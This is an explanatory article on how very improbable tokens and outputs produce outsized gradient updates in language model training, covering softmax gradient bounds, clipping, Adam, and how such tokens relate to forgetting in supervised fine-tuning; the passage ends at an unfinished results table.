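# How very unlikely outputs produce outsized updates in language model training

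## What training signal does a language model get from one output?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to make a given output more probable or, in some methods, less probable. Both the initial training on web pages and the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant work this way. Outputs that the model would almost never produce tend to cause the largest adjustments.

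### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any number. Here the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and in most contexts nearly all of them have probabilities close to zero.

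Because of the division, no probability can change on its own. If training raises the logit of "that" from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves the other three logits unchanged, the probability of "that" rises from 0.08 to 0.19 and the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.39.

Training uses the logarithm of the probability, called the log-likelihood. This is about −0.8 for "all" and about −2.5 for "that", and it would be zero for a token the model predicted with certainty. The log-likelihood of a longer output is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", the two-word output "all the" has a log-likelihood of about −1.1, or a probability of 0.34.

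Length alone makes an output improbable. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of roughly 0.00003, even though none of its tokens is surprising. Researchers often correct for length by using perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it did about as well as someone guessing coin tosses.

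### One step changes many predictions

Training adjusts numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions, to reduce a single number called the loss. When the aim is to imitate a text, the loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. For example, the loss on the last token of "So long and thanks for all" is 0.8, but it would be 2.5 if "that" replaced "all".

The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that most quickly alters this loss. In its basic form, a training step follows a short rule:

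new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small positive number that developers choose in advance. It scales the gradients of all outputs by the same factor, so it doesn't even out the differences between them. Developers usually average the gradients of several examples before taking a step, and an example with a large gradient contributes more to that average than the others. To make an output less probable, they take a step in the opposite direction, called a negative update.

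Training a model to predict the word after "So long and thanks for" can also change its other predictions. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, training adjusts all the weights of the network, and the same weights produce every prediction the model makes. Ren (2025) demonstrates this effect in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After a single training step on an image of a "4", with the learning rate set high to make the effect visible, the network also gave the label "4" a higher probability for an image of a "9". The predictions for a "0", which looks quite different, hardly changed.

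Ren expresses this side effect as the product of three factors, scaled by the learning rate. The first is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the target. The second is the similarity between the two inputs as measured by the network's gradients, which often agrees with human judgement. The third adjusts for the constraint that probabilities on the second input must sum to one. Improbable outputs affect the first factor, because the gap is widest when the model gave the target almost no probability.

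Training a language model on some answers also changes the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. During training, they measured the log-likelihood of other responses to 500 of those prompts. Paraphrases of the preferred answer became more probable at first and then less so, although the models never trained on them. The words of the answer in random order became steadily less probable. An answer to one training question kept becoming more probable as a reply to a different question. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this could explain some hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, but they measured changes in probability and did not count wrong answers.

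### Five kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of the relevant methods. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with suitable answers, written by people or by another model. At each position, the model receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have produced different ones, and the training step raises the probability of the correct next token. Other tokens lose probability only because the total must remain one.

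Unlikelihood training applies a penalty that lowers the probability of particular tokens developers do not want, such as a word the model has just produced and tends to repeat. Developers usually combine it with ordinary imitation, so that the same step can raise the probability of the correct token and lower that of an unwanted one.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response), and training favours the chosen one. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the log-likelihood of each response with its value under a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. DPO pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes weaken once the log-likelihood gap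 in favour of the chosen response is larger than it was under the reference model.

Unlearning is meant to remove something the model has learned, such as private information or a copyrighted book. The most direct method is gradient ascent, which reverses the imitation step to increase the prediction loss on the text to be forgotten. By itself, it only lowers probabilities. Many versions also train the model in the ordinary way on other text, to protect the abilities developers want to keep, so they raise some probabilities and lower others.

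In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which are graded by a scoring rule or a second model. For a mathematics problem, the grade may depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Training raises the probability of answers that scored well and, in most current methods, lowers that of answers that scored badly.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a single formula, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by a weight and averages the results over the response. The weight is the same positive number for every token in supervised fine-tuning, while in reinforcement learning it depends on the score and can be negative. Gradient ascent also fits the formula, with a constant negative weight. According to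 Ren, fine-tuning methods differ mainly in where the training outputs come from, how strongly they weight each output, whether the weights can be negative, and whether the weights vary from token to token.

### Where the outputs come from

Researchers call an output on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a human writer, another model or a much older version of the same one. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that chooses outputs.) Supervised fine-tuning normally uses off-policy data, reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy data, and preference training can use either.

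Sampling from the model filters out improbable tokens. In the textbook example, the model would produce "that" about eight times in a hundred and would almost never produce a token with a probability of one in a million. A fixed dataset has no such filter, so its tokens go into training however improbable they are under the model. Someone may have written "So long and thanks for nothing", misspelled a word, or stated a fact that the model never learned. Ren and Sutherland make this point about preference data: when people or other models wrote both the chosen and the rejected response, both are likely to have low probability under the model being trained.

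Improbable tokens are usually a minority even in off-policy data. *SoFT* (2026) examined several sources of fine-tuning data, and in one of them, a set of tool-use examples, 87.0% of the tokens already had a probability above 0.9 before training. *PG-SFT* (2026) measured perplexity in records of an AI agent working on multi-turn tasks. In one record, the median turn had a perplexity of 1.51, equivalent to an average probability of about 0.66 per token, and a tenth of the turns exceeded 2.22. The whole dataset had a long tail of much less predictable turns. Some of the improbable tokens reflected only a writer's style, while others expressed the decisions that the training was supposed to teach.

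On-policy training behaves differently, although improbable tokens still occur in it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at the positions where their predictions had diverged most. Only about 5% of the new top-ranked tokens at those positions had started with a probability below 0.01 under a method called DAPO, and almost none had under another method, SimpleRL. Reinforcement learning had mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. Yet *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzed a DAPO training step and found that low-probability tokens accounted for most of the total gradient, even though the model seldom sampled them.

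An output can also become improbable during training. Unlearning often starts with text that the model predicts well, and each step of gradient ascent makes that text less probable.

### The central claim

Training on an output that the model gives a very low probability produces a much larger gradient than training on one it already predicts well. A few such unlikely outputs can therefore dominate an update, whether the aim is to raise or lower their probability. This is partly because the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p, an identity that *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses in its derivation. When p is very small, the inverse-probability factor 1/p is very large, although the softmax cancels much of its effect.

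*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compared the probabilities of training tokens before and after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest probabilities rose most, and the highest barely changed. This fits the claim that very unlikely outputs produce outsized updates, but it is weak support on its own because a token with a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise.

Research repeatedly raises the concern that these large updates cause three kinds of harm. One is instability, in which the loss or the gradient swings widely or grows out of control. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) describes a case in models that learn to fill in missing parts of a text. When the model had little context, it often gave the correct tokens probabilities near zero, and these tokens dominated the loss. Including them in training made the gradient and the loss grow by several orders of magnitude.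 Discarding tokens with a probability below 0.2 kept the gradient stable.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before a round of training. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes most of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning to tokens that the original model found improbable, and reports 11.54% less forgetting on unfamiliar tasks when training limits those tokens' influence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This is consistent with the first result but doesn't isolate the effect of token probability, because on-policy and off-policy data also differ in other ways.

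The remaining harm is the off-target effect, a change in the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the training data. Some spillover will occur because the model uses the same parameters for different inputs, and a larger step should cause more of it, other things being equal. Ren and Sutherland saw a milder, related effect in which answers gained probability under the wrong question, but their experiment did not separate improbable training answers from probable ones.

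## How much larger is the gradient from a very unlikely output?

A very unlikely output can produce a gradient tens or hundreds of times as large as the gradient from an output the model already predicts well. This is far less than you would expect from the inverse-probability factor alone.

### Why the gradient does not become infinite

Let p be the probability of the output used in training, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The slope of log p is 1/p, so the chain rule of calculus gives

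∇ log p = ∇p / p

When p falls from 0.98 to 0.0001, ∇p shrinks too, so the gradient grows by less than the factor of 9,800 it would if ∇p stayed the same size. ∇p shrinks because a change in a logit multiplies a token's odds instead of adding a fixed amount to its probability. Raising one logit by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whether the token's probability started at 0.5 or at one in a million.

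Under the softmax, the slope of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p). With respect to the logit of another token, whose probability is q, the slope is −pq. Dividing by p leaves 1 − p and −q, so the factor 1/p has disappeared. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, set out this derivation in full. The gradient of log p on the logits is

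one-hot target − predicted probabilities

where the one-hot target is a list with a 1 for the training token and a 0 for every other token. No entry in this gradient can exceed 1 in size, however improbable the token.

The overall size of a gradient is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The training token's own entry is 1 − p. The other entries also add up to 1 − p in size, and their effect on the norm depends on how the model divides that probability among the other tokens. An even division gives the smallest norm, and a single token holding all of it gives the largest. With N tokens in the vocabulary,

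(1 − p) × √(N/(N − 1)) ≤ norm ≤ (1 − p) × √2

With a real vocabulary size, √(N/(N − 1)) is almost exactly 1, so the gradient from an output with negligible probability has a norm between 1 and 1.41. The norm is near 1.41 if the model was confident in another token, and near 1 if it had no strong prediction. Some papers instead add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which gives exactly 2(1 − p). *GAW-PO* (2026), a preference-training method, uses this sum.

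Most of the growth in the gradient happens before an output becomes very unlikely. As p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the factor 1 − p grows fiftyfold, but as p falls further to one in a million, the factor only doubles, even though the loss rises from 0.7 to 13.8. Very large ratios between gradients therefore arise mainly because well-predicted outputs produce almost no gradient.

A negative update reverses the sign of the gradient without changing its size. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gradient therefore stays constant even after an output has lost almost all its probability.

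### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.0199 and 0.0001 to three possible outputs. The table shows the gradient on the logits when training raises the log-probability of each output.

| Probability (p) | 1/p | Gradient on the three logits | Norm | Norm × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.02, −0.0199, −0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.0199 | 50.3 | −0.98, 0.9801, −0.0001 | 1.39 | 0.028 |
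| 0.0001 | 10,000 | −0.98, −0.0199, 0.9999 | 1.40 | 0.00014 |

The third output's gradient norm is about 50 times the first's, while its 1/p is 9,800 times as large. Its norm is barely larger than the second's, although the second output is 199 times as probable.

If a training step moved the logits directly, by 0.1 times the gradient for the third output, that output's probability would rise only from 0.0001 to about 0.00012. Its gradient norm would still be 1.40 on the next pass, and the output would take about 60 such steps to reach a probability of one half. Repeated training on the same unlikely output can therefore produce a long series of large gradients.

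The first of those steps also raises the second output's probability from 0.0199 to about 0.0219, because its logit falls much less than the first output's. The second output gains about 90 times as much probability as the output being trained on.

### From the logits to the parameters

A real model computes its logits through a stack of layers rather than storing them as separate adjustable numbers. Training passes the gradient back from the logits through each layer in turn. Each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output.

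Yang and colleagues extend the bound through these layers under an assumption about the Jacobians. Their proof requires every layer to multiply the gradient's norm by at least some positive constant c and at most some constant d. For a token that training weights by w, the gradient at the output of any layer then satisfies

C × |w| × √(N/(N − 1)) × (1 − p) ≤ norm ≤ D × |w| × √2 × (1 − p)

where C is the product of the constants c for all later layers, and D is the product of the constants d. In reinforcement learning, w is roughly the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the model's other answers to the same question.

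The upper limit means that a finite network cannot reintroduce the 1/p factor, but the lower limit is less useful. If c were 0.5 and d were 2 in each of 30 layers, D would be about 10¹⁸ times C. A likely token could then have a larger gradient than an unlikely one without violating the bound.

The assumption also fails at the output layer. This layer converts a hidden state, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, into a much longer list of logits, so it cannot preserve every possible logit gradient during backpropagation. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) studied five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that 95–99% of the norm of the logit gradient did not pass back through this layer. They averaged over ordinary web text, so their measurements do not establish whether likely and unlikely tokens lose the same share.

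Godey and Artzi consider the compression harmful to training. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) disputes this. Murugan accepts that the compression occurs but points out that the part of the gradient it removes still trains the output layer. When Murugan removed that part from the output layer's update in a very small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

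The gradient for the output layer's weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the hidden state, and its norm is the product of their norms. If the output layer has its own weights, a single very unlikely token therefore produces a parameter gradient at least about as large as the norm of the hidden state, whatever happens in the earlier layers. This lower limit is firmer than the one that relies on every Jacobian.

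*ProFit* (2026) derives another lower limit on the gradient by assuming that the parameters can move the logits in every direction, and concludes that less probable tokens inevitably produce larger parameter gradients. That conclusion does not follow from a lower limit, because a more probable token's gradient could still be larger. However, Yang and colleagues measured gradients across all of a model's parameters and found them roughly proportional to 1 − p, so the pattern on the logits appears to carry over to the parameters in practice.

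### Why papers disagree about rare outputs

The last column of the table shows how much each output contributes on average when the model generates its own training data. In 10,000 samples, the first output would appear about 9,800 times, the second 199 times and the third once. The first output's combined gradients would be about 200 times as large as the third's single large gradient. A fixed dataset can contain unlikely outputs more often than the model would generate them. If each output appears once, the third contributes 50 times as much as the first.

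The difference between the average update and the update from a single sample explains much of an apparent contradiction in the research. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue that unlikely correct answers receive infrequent and small updates in reinforcement learning. They write the gradient as the advantage times p times ∇ log p, where p is the probability of the answer. The factor p is correct for the average over all the answers the model might sample. The update from one sampled answer doesn't include p, because p is already reflected in how often that answer is sampled. Unlikely answers are therefore rarely sampled and contribute little to the average update, but the update can be large when one is sampled.

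An output's rarity can be a serious problem in itself. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their scores. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 92% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues note that all the advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

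Some objectives contain p in place of log p, so the gradient keeps the factor p even for a fixed output. The gradient for the third output in the example then has a norm of 0.00014 instead of 1.40. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) identifies this problem in methods that mix a model's own answers with those of a stronger teacher. Its correction approximately restores the log-likelihood gradient while a token's probability is below about 0.1, and switches off above that.

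*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy tokens take up most of the training signal because they are so common. It states this for the average gradient of an easy token, which conflicts with the softmax bound once the model predicts such tokens well. The claim is more plausible for the total gradient from all easy tokens. In the tool-use data that *SoFT* examined, 87% of tokens had a probability above 0.9, so each one's logit gradient had a norm of at most 0.14. Even at that limit, the gradient norms of 87 easy tokens would add up to those of at most about a dozen tokens with probabilities near zero.

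"Rare" can also mean that a word seldom occurs in the training text. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, over a whole training run, the embedding of a token that occurs once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal as the embedding of a token that occurs about a million times. The estimate reflects the number of occurrences, so the gradient at each one could still be large.

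*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that low-probability tokens supplied most of the gradient in a reinforcement-learning step. This is also compatible with unlikely tokens being sampled less often. In the three-output example, the second output appears in only 2% of samples but supplies half of the average gradient norm. Positions where the model is uncertain contribute even more. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the norm is 0.95 whichever one is sampled, about 17 times the average of 0.055 in the three-output example. Most of the gradient in on-policy training can therefore come from moderately unlikely tokens, while one-in-ten-thousand tokens contribute little.

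A large gradient from an unlikely output does not necessarily distort training, because many smaller gradients can balance it. Suppose the three outputs occur exactly as often as the model predicts, and training gives each occurrence the same weight. Over 10,000 samples, the third output's logit receives one upward push of 0.9999 and 9,999 downward pushes of 0.0001, which cancel. In a fixed dataset, the average push on a token's logit is the token's actual frequency in that context minus the model's probability for it. For an unlikely token, this average is large only if the token occurs much more often than the model predicts. A small batch, however, may contain the one large push without the thousands of small ones that would balance it.

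### Adding up a whole response

The gradient of a response, like its log-likelihood, is a sum over the response's tokens. The probability of the whole response is a poor predictor of the gradient's size.

The earlier response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. A second response is about equally improbable overall, but 99 of its tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.00003. The first response spreads its gradient evenly, with a norm of 0.10 to 0.14 on the logits at each position. In the second, the unlikely token accounts for almost the entire gradient, with a norm of at least 1, while the other 99 norms add up to no more than 0.14.

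This problem arose in *GAW-PO*, which computes a typical gradient direction for each chosen response. Without a correction, the few least probable tokens determined that direction, so the method divides each token's contribution by 2(1 − p) to give every token equal weight at the logits. The parameter gradients can still differ in size, because the layers can enlarge some contributions more than others.

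Token gradients can also reinforce or cancel one another. If the 100 gradients in the first response passed through the layers with equal strength, their sum could be as large as 14 if they all pointed the same way, but only about 1 if their directions were unrelated. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning, tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient with a norm 409% of the full gradient's, while those above 0.8 produced one with a norm of 50%. A group's gradient can be larger than the full gradient because other tokens partly cancel it, or because the calculation averages each group over its own smaller number of tokens. These percentages are therefore not shares of the update, but the eightfold difference between the groups is consistent with the softmax bound.

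Averaging the loss over the tokens in a response divides each token's gradient by the number of tokens, so the gradients' relative sizes stay the same, but an unlikely token contributes less to the update in a long response than in a short one.

### What gradient clipping changes

Developers usually limit the size of an update by clipping the gradient. In the standard version, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes, they choose a threshold and compute the norm of the gradient for the whole batch. If the norm exceeds the threshold, they scale the gradient down until its norm equals the threshold, without changing its direction.

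Clipping a batch's gradient scales every example's contribution by the same factor, so it does not reduce an unlikely output's share of the update. Suppose such an output contributes a gradient of norm 10, and all the other examples together contribute a gradient of norm 1 in a perpendicular direction. Clipping to a threshold of 1 reduces these contributions to about 0.995 and 0.0995. The ratio is still ten to one, and the other examples have lost about nine-tenths of their effect. This fits the observation in *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), based on earlier work, that clipping does not in general protect a model from wrong labels.

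In the same way, a gradient spike in one part of a network can suppress learning everywhere else. *Reactive Optimizers* describes an image-generation model in which one component caused 17 of 18 recorded gradient spikes. Giving each block of parameters a separate threshold, based on that block's recent gradients, stopped a spike in one block from reducing the updates to the others.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports that in some architectures, an input token with an embedding close to zero can produce a gradient as large as 10³⁵. Common training software computes the gradient norm by summing squares in a number format with a maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so any entry above 1.8 × 10¹⁹ makes the computed norm infinite. Clipping then multiplies every gradient in the batch by zero, and no error message appears. These spikes come from how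 the layers process tiny embeddings and do not require an unlikely output, but they illustrate how large the constant D can become in the bound of Yang and colleagues.

In a stable pretraining run, clipping may hardly matter. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used a threshold of 1.0 and found that clipping affected only 0.16% of steps after warm-up. Its training steps averaged about five million tokens, so a single unlikely token had little weight. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, in which one token can have far more weight.

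### What Adam changes

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. A simple optimiser multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, but most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares (Kingma and Ba, 2014, *Adam*). It divides the first average by the square root of the second, then multiplies the result by the learning rate.

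Multiplying all gradients by 1,000 therefore barely changes the steps. With the default settings, no parameter can move by more than about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. A parameter reaches that limit when it receives its first gradient after a long series of zeros.

Adam reduces the effect of an isolated spike without removing it. If a parameter's gradients have alternated between 1 and −1 and one gradient of 50 arrives, the next step is about 2.7 times the learning rate. Adam's running average of the gradients fades gradually, so the spike keeps moving the parameter for several more steps. Including the first step, it moves the parameter by about 27 times the learning rate. A single gradient of 1 would have moved it by a total of one learning rate, so Adam has reduced a 50-fold difference to about 27-fold. With the default settings, this ratio cannot exceed about 32, however large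 the spike.

The spike also raises the average of squared gradients, which cuts the parameter's later steps to about half their normal size. This increase in the average takes roughly 700 steps to shrink by half.

Adam works with the average gradient of a batch, so it does not rebalance the examples inside the batch. If unlikely tokens determine the sign of that average for most parameters, they determine the direction of the update even when its size is normal. Yang and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for their main training runs, but they used plain gradient steps to show that unlikely tokens dominate. The probability changes they measured therefore do not show exactly how strong the effect is under AdamW.

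Adam can increase the training signal from words that are rare in the training text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model with Adam and with plain gradient descent. Adam made progress on words of every frequency, while gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, whose gradients are small on average because the words seldom appear. In a simpler model, fixing the overall length of the gradient helped less than using only the sign of each entry, which, like Adam, adjusts the update for each parameter separately.

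A sudden jump in the loss is not enough to show that an unlikely output caused it, because Adam can also make training unstable. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that Adam's average of squared gradients shrank during quiet periods before the loss jumped. As this average shrinks, Adam takes larger steps for a gradient of the same size, which can cause instability. In a model with 187 million parameters, making the average respond faster to new gradients reduced the number of spikes.

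## Do unlikely tokens cause forgetting in supervised fine-tuning?

Unlikely tokens seem to cause some, but not all, of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. Removing them from training, or limiting how far training can raise their probability, usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities. However, models also forget when they train on outputs that were already fairly likely.

*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* makes the stronger claim that these tokens cause most of the forgetting. Testing this claim requires experiments that change only how training treats the unlikely tokens.

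### Removing unlikely tokens

The most direct experiment leaves unlikely tokens out of the loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) call this selective token masking in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. Before training, they use the model to compute the probability of every token in the reference answers, then mask each token whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A single token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is its probability, so their usual threshold of 2.5 masks tokens with a probability below 0.4.

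Wu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on either MBPP, a set of short Python problems, or MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on other tasks, such as science questions and database queries. Llama 3 8B lost an average of 34.7% of its accuracy on these tasks after ordinary training on MBPP, and 14.1% after ordinary training on MATH. With masking, the losses were 0.2% and 0.3%.

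Ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline, though, because it also lowered accuracy on the training task, by 2.2% on MBPP and by 17.8% on MATH. Wu and colleagues removed most of the damage without any masking by cutting the learning rate by a factor of 200. With this change, Llama's performance drop on other tasks after MBPP training shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its accuracy on MBPP rose by 1.3%.

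They also compared different groups of tokens by training Gemma 2 2B on MBPP and masking one group at a time.

| Masked tokens | Share of all tokens | Change on other tasks | Change on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| Probability below 0.001 | 6.3% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Probability below 0.1 | 15.1% | −0.7% | −10.4% |
| Probability below 0.4 | 23.8% | +0.4% | 0.0% |
| Random tokens | 25% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
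| Most probable tokens | 25% | −7.9% | −18.7% |

Masking only the tokens with probabilities below 0.001 prevented more than 90% of the forgetting. This supports the claim that a few very unlikely tokens cause most of it.

The last two rows weaken that support. Masking random tokens prevented 77% of the forgetting, and masking the most probable tokens prevented 79%. The most probable tokens produce almost no gradient, so masking them should have made little difference. The unmasked run may have been unstable, since Wu and colleagues give three different figures for its change on MBPP, ranging from −15.5% to −25.2%. If the random mask is the fairer baseline, the unlikely tokens account for about 9 percentage points of forgetting rather than 38.

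Masking keeps the model's weights close to their starting values, which may help but doesn't fully explain the benefit. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In Llama, masking reduced the size of the learned change from 17.75 to 0.55. They also trained on all the tokens with regularisation, which discourages large weight changes. One of these runs changed the weights by a similar amount, 0.54, but lost 11.2% on other tasks, while the masked model gained 1.9%. The regularised runs varied widely, however, and another with a slightly larger weight change lost only 3.5%.

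### Limiting how far a token can move

Developers can also keep the unlikely tokens and limit their effect. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* uses token-wise clipping, which, unlike ordinary gradient clipping, restricts how far an update can change each token's probability. This reduced forgetting and improved performance after later reinforcement learning by 7.09% on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The model's internal representations also stayed closer to their original state.

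Clipping reduced forgetting on unfamiliar tasks by 11.54%, which is small for an intervention aimed at the supposed main cause. If the figure is a share of the original forgetting, nearly nine-tenths of it remained. Clipping limits the influence of unlikely tokens but doesn't remove it, so the result neither refutes nor establishes the claim that they are the main cause.

A related method, proximal supervised fine-tuning, comes from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. It compares each training token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Let r be the current probability divided by the older one. The gradient is then

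r × ∇ log p if r is at most 1 + ε, and zero otherwise

In the main experiments, ε was 0.28, so a token stopped contributing once its probability had risen by more than 28%. Because the older copy is updated during training, a token's probability can keep rising in stages.

The method has no specific rule for unlikely tokens, but its limit mostly affects them. A token whose probability starts above 0.78 can never reach the limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the earlier three-output example, the output with a probability of 0.0001 would pass the limit after two steps, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would keep raising its probability for dozens more.

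Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, using both ordinary fine-tuning and the proximal version. The results differed most on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. Llama's score fell from 78.1 to 33.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.8 after the proximal version. Qwen's score fell from 73.9 to 54.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 73.0 after the proximal version. On the mathematics benchmarks, the proximal version scored about one point lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

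The advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning. Llama averaged 62.0 on benchmarks outside mathematics when reinforcement learning followed proximal fine-tuning, and 53.2 when it followed ordinary fine-tuning. The proximal version also scored slightly higher in mathematics, at 41.8 against 40.5. Reinforcement learning did not repair the damage to instruction following, as the ordinary version still scored only 31.9 on IFEval.

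Zhu and colleagues also tried a warm-up phase of ordinary fine-tuning before the proximal phase. Llama's IFEval score then fell to 33.1, about as low as with ordinary fine-tuning throughout. Much of the damage may therefore happen early, when the training answers are least likely under the model.

### Unlikely tokens and the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, looked at which tokens were unlikely. Their main dataset, MedCalc, contains about 10,000 patient notes with questions that require a medical calculation. In all six models they examined, the median token in the reference answers had a probability close to 1, even though the models did poorly on the task. The few unlikely tokens usually reflected either missing medical knowledge or a difference in writing style. One such token was the number in a conversion factor for opioid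 doses. A model that never learned these tokens would avoid some disruption but might also fail to learn what the training was meant to teach.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how large each update can be before forgetting may exceed a chosen tolerance:

largest safe step ∝ tolerated forgetting / √s

where s is the expected number of unlikely tokens per training example. Four times as many unlikely tokens would therefore halve the safe step. The formula comes from an upper bound, so it describes what their theory can guarantee and does not predict how much a model will forget.

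They use the formula to explain an experiment on classifying shopping-search results. Models tolerated a learning rate five times as high when the training answers contained only a label instead of reasoning followed by a label. Answers without reasoning have fewer unlikely tokens, but they also have fewer tokens overall, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of token probability.

The learning rate had a large effect on forgetting. On MedCalc, three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters averaged 0.56 on the medical task and 0.38 on general benchmarks at the higher of two learning rates. At one-fifth of that rate, they averaged 0.53 and 0.69. Keeping the higher rate but giving unlikely tokens less weight raised the general score only to 0.50. A lower learning rate shrinks every token's contribution in the same proportion, so these results suggest that forgetting depends at least as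 much on the overall size of the change to the model as on the unlikely tokens.

### When the model is confident in another answer

A token can be unlikely because the model puts most of its probability on another token, or because it spreads probability across many plausible ones. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that forgetting comes mainly from the first kind, which it calls confident conflicts. For instance, the model may give "ball" a high probability where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

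They distinguish the two cases using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01 in two different contexts. In one, the model gives the remaining 0.99 to a single other token, and the entropy is 0.06. In the other, it gives 0.01 to each of 99 other tokens, and the entropy is 4.6. A rule based only on the training token's probability would treat the two contexts alike.

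Diao and colleagues attribute the harm to the very large gradient that a confident conflict produces. But the gradient on the logits is only about 1.4 times as large in the confident context as in the uncertain one. The contexts differ more in what the update overwrites. By the time the training token reaches a probability of 0.5, the token the model originally favored in the confident context has fallen from nearly 1 to about 0.5. In the uncertain context, each alternative has fallen only from 0.01 to about 0.005.

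In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. Their full method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, keeps every token but multiplies its loss by a weight:

weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens / log 20

The weight is about 0.02 in the confident context above and 1 in the uncertain one. It is also close to zero for tokens the model confidently predicts correctly, but their gradients are already small.

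The main experiments used 19,000 correct mathematics answers written by a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. The table shows each model's average score on three general benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
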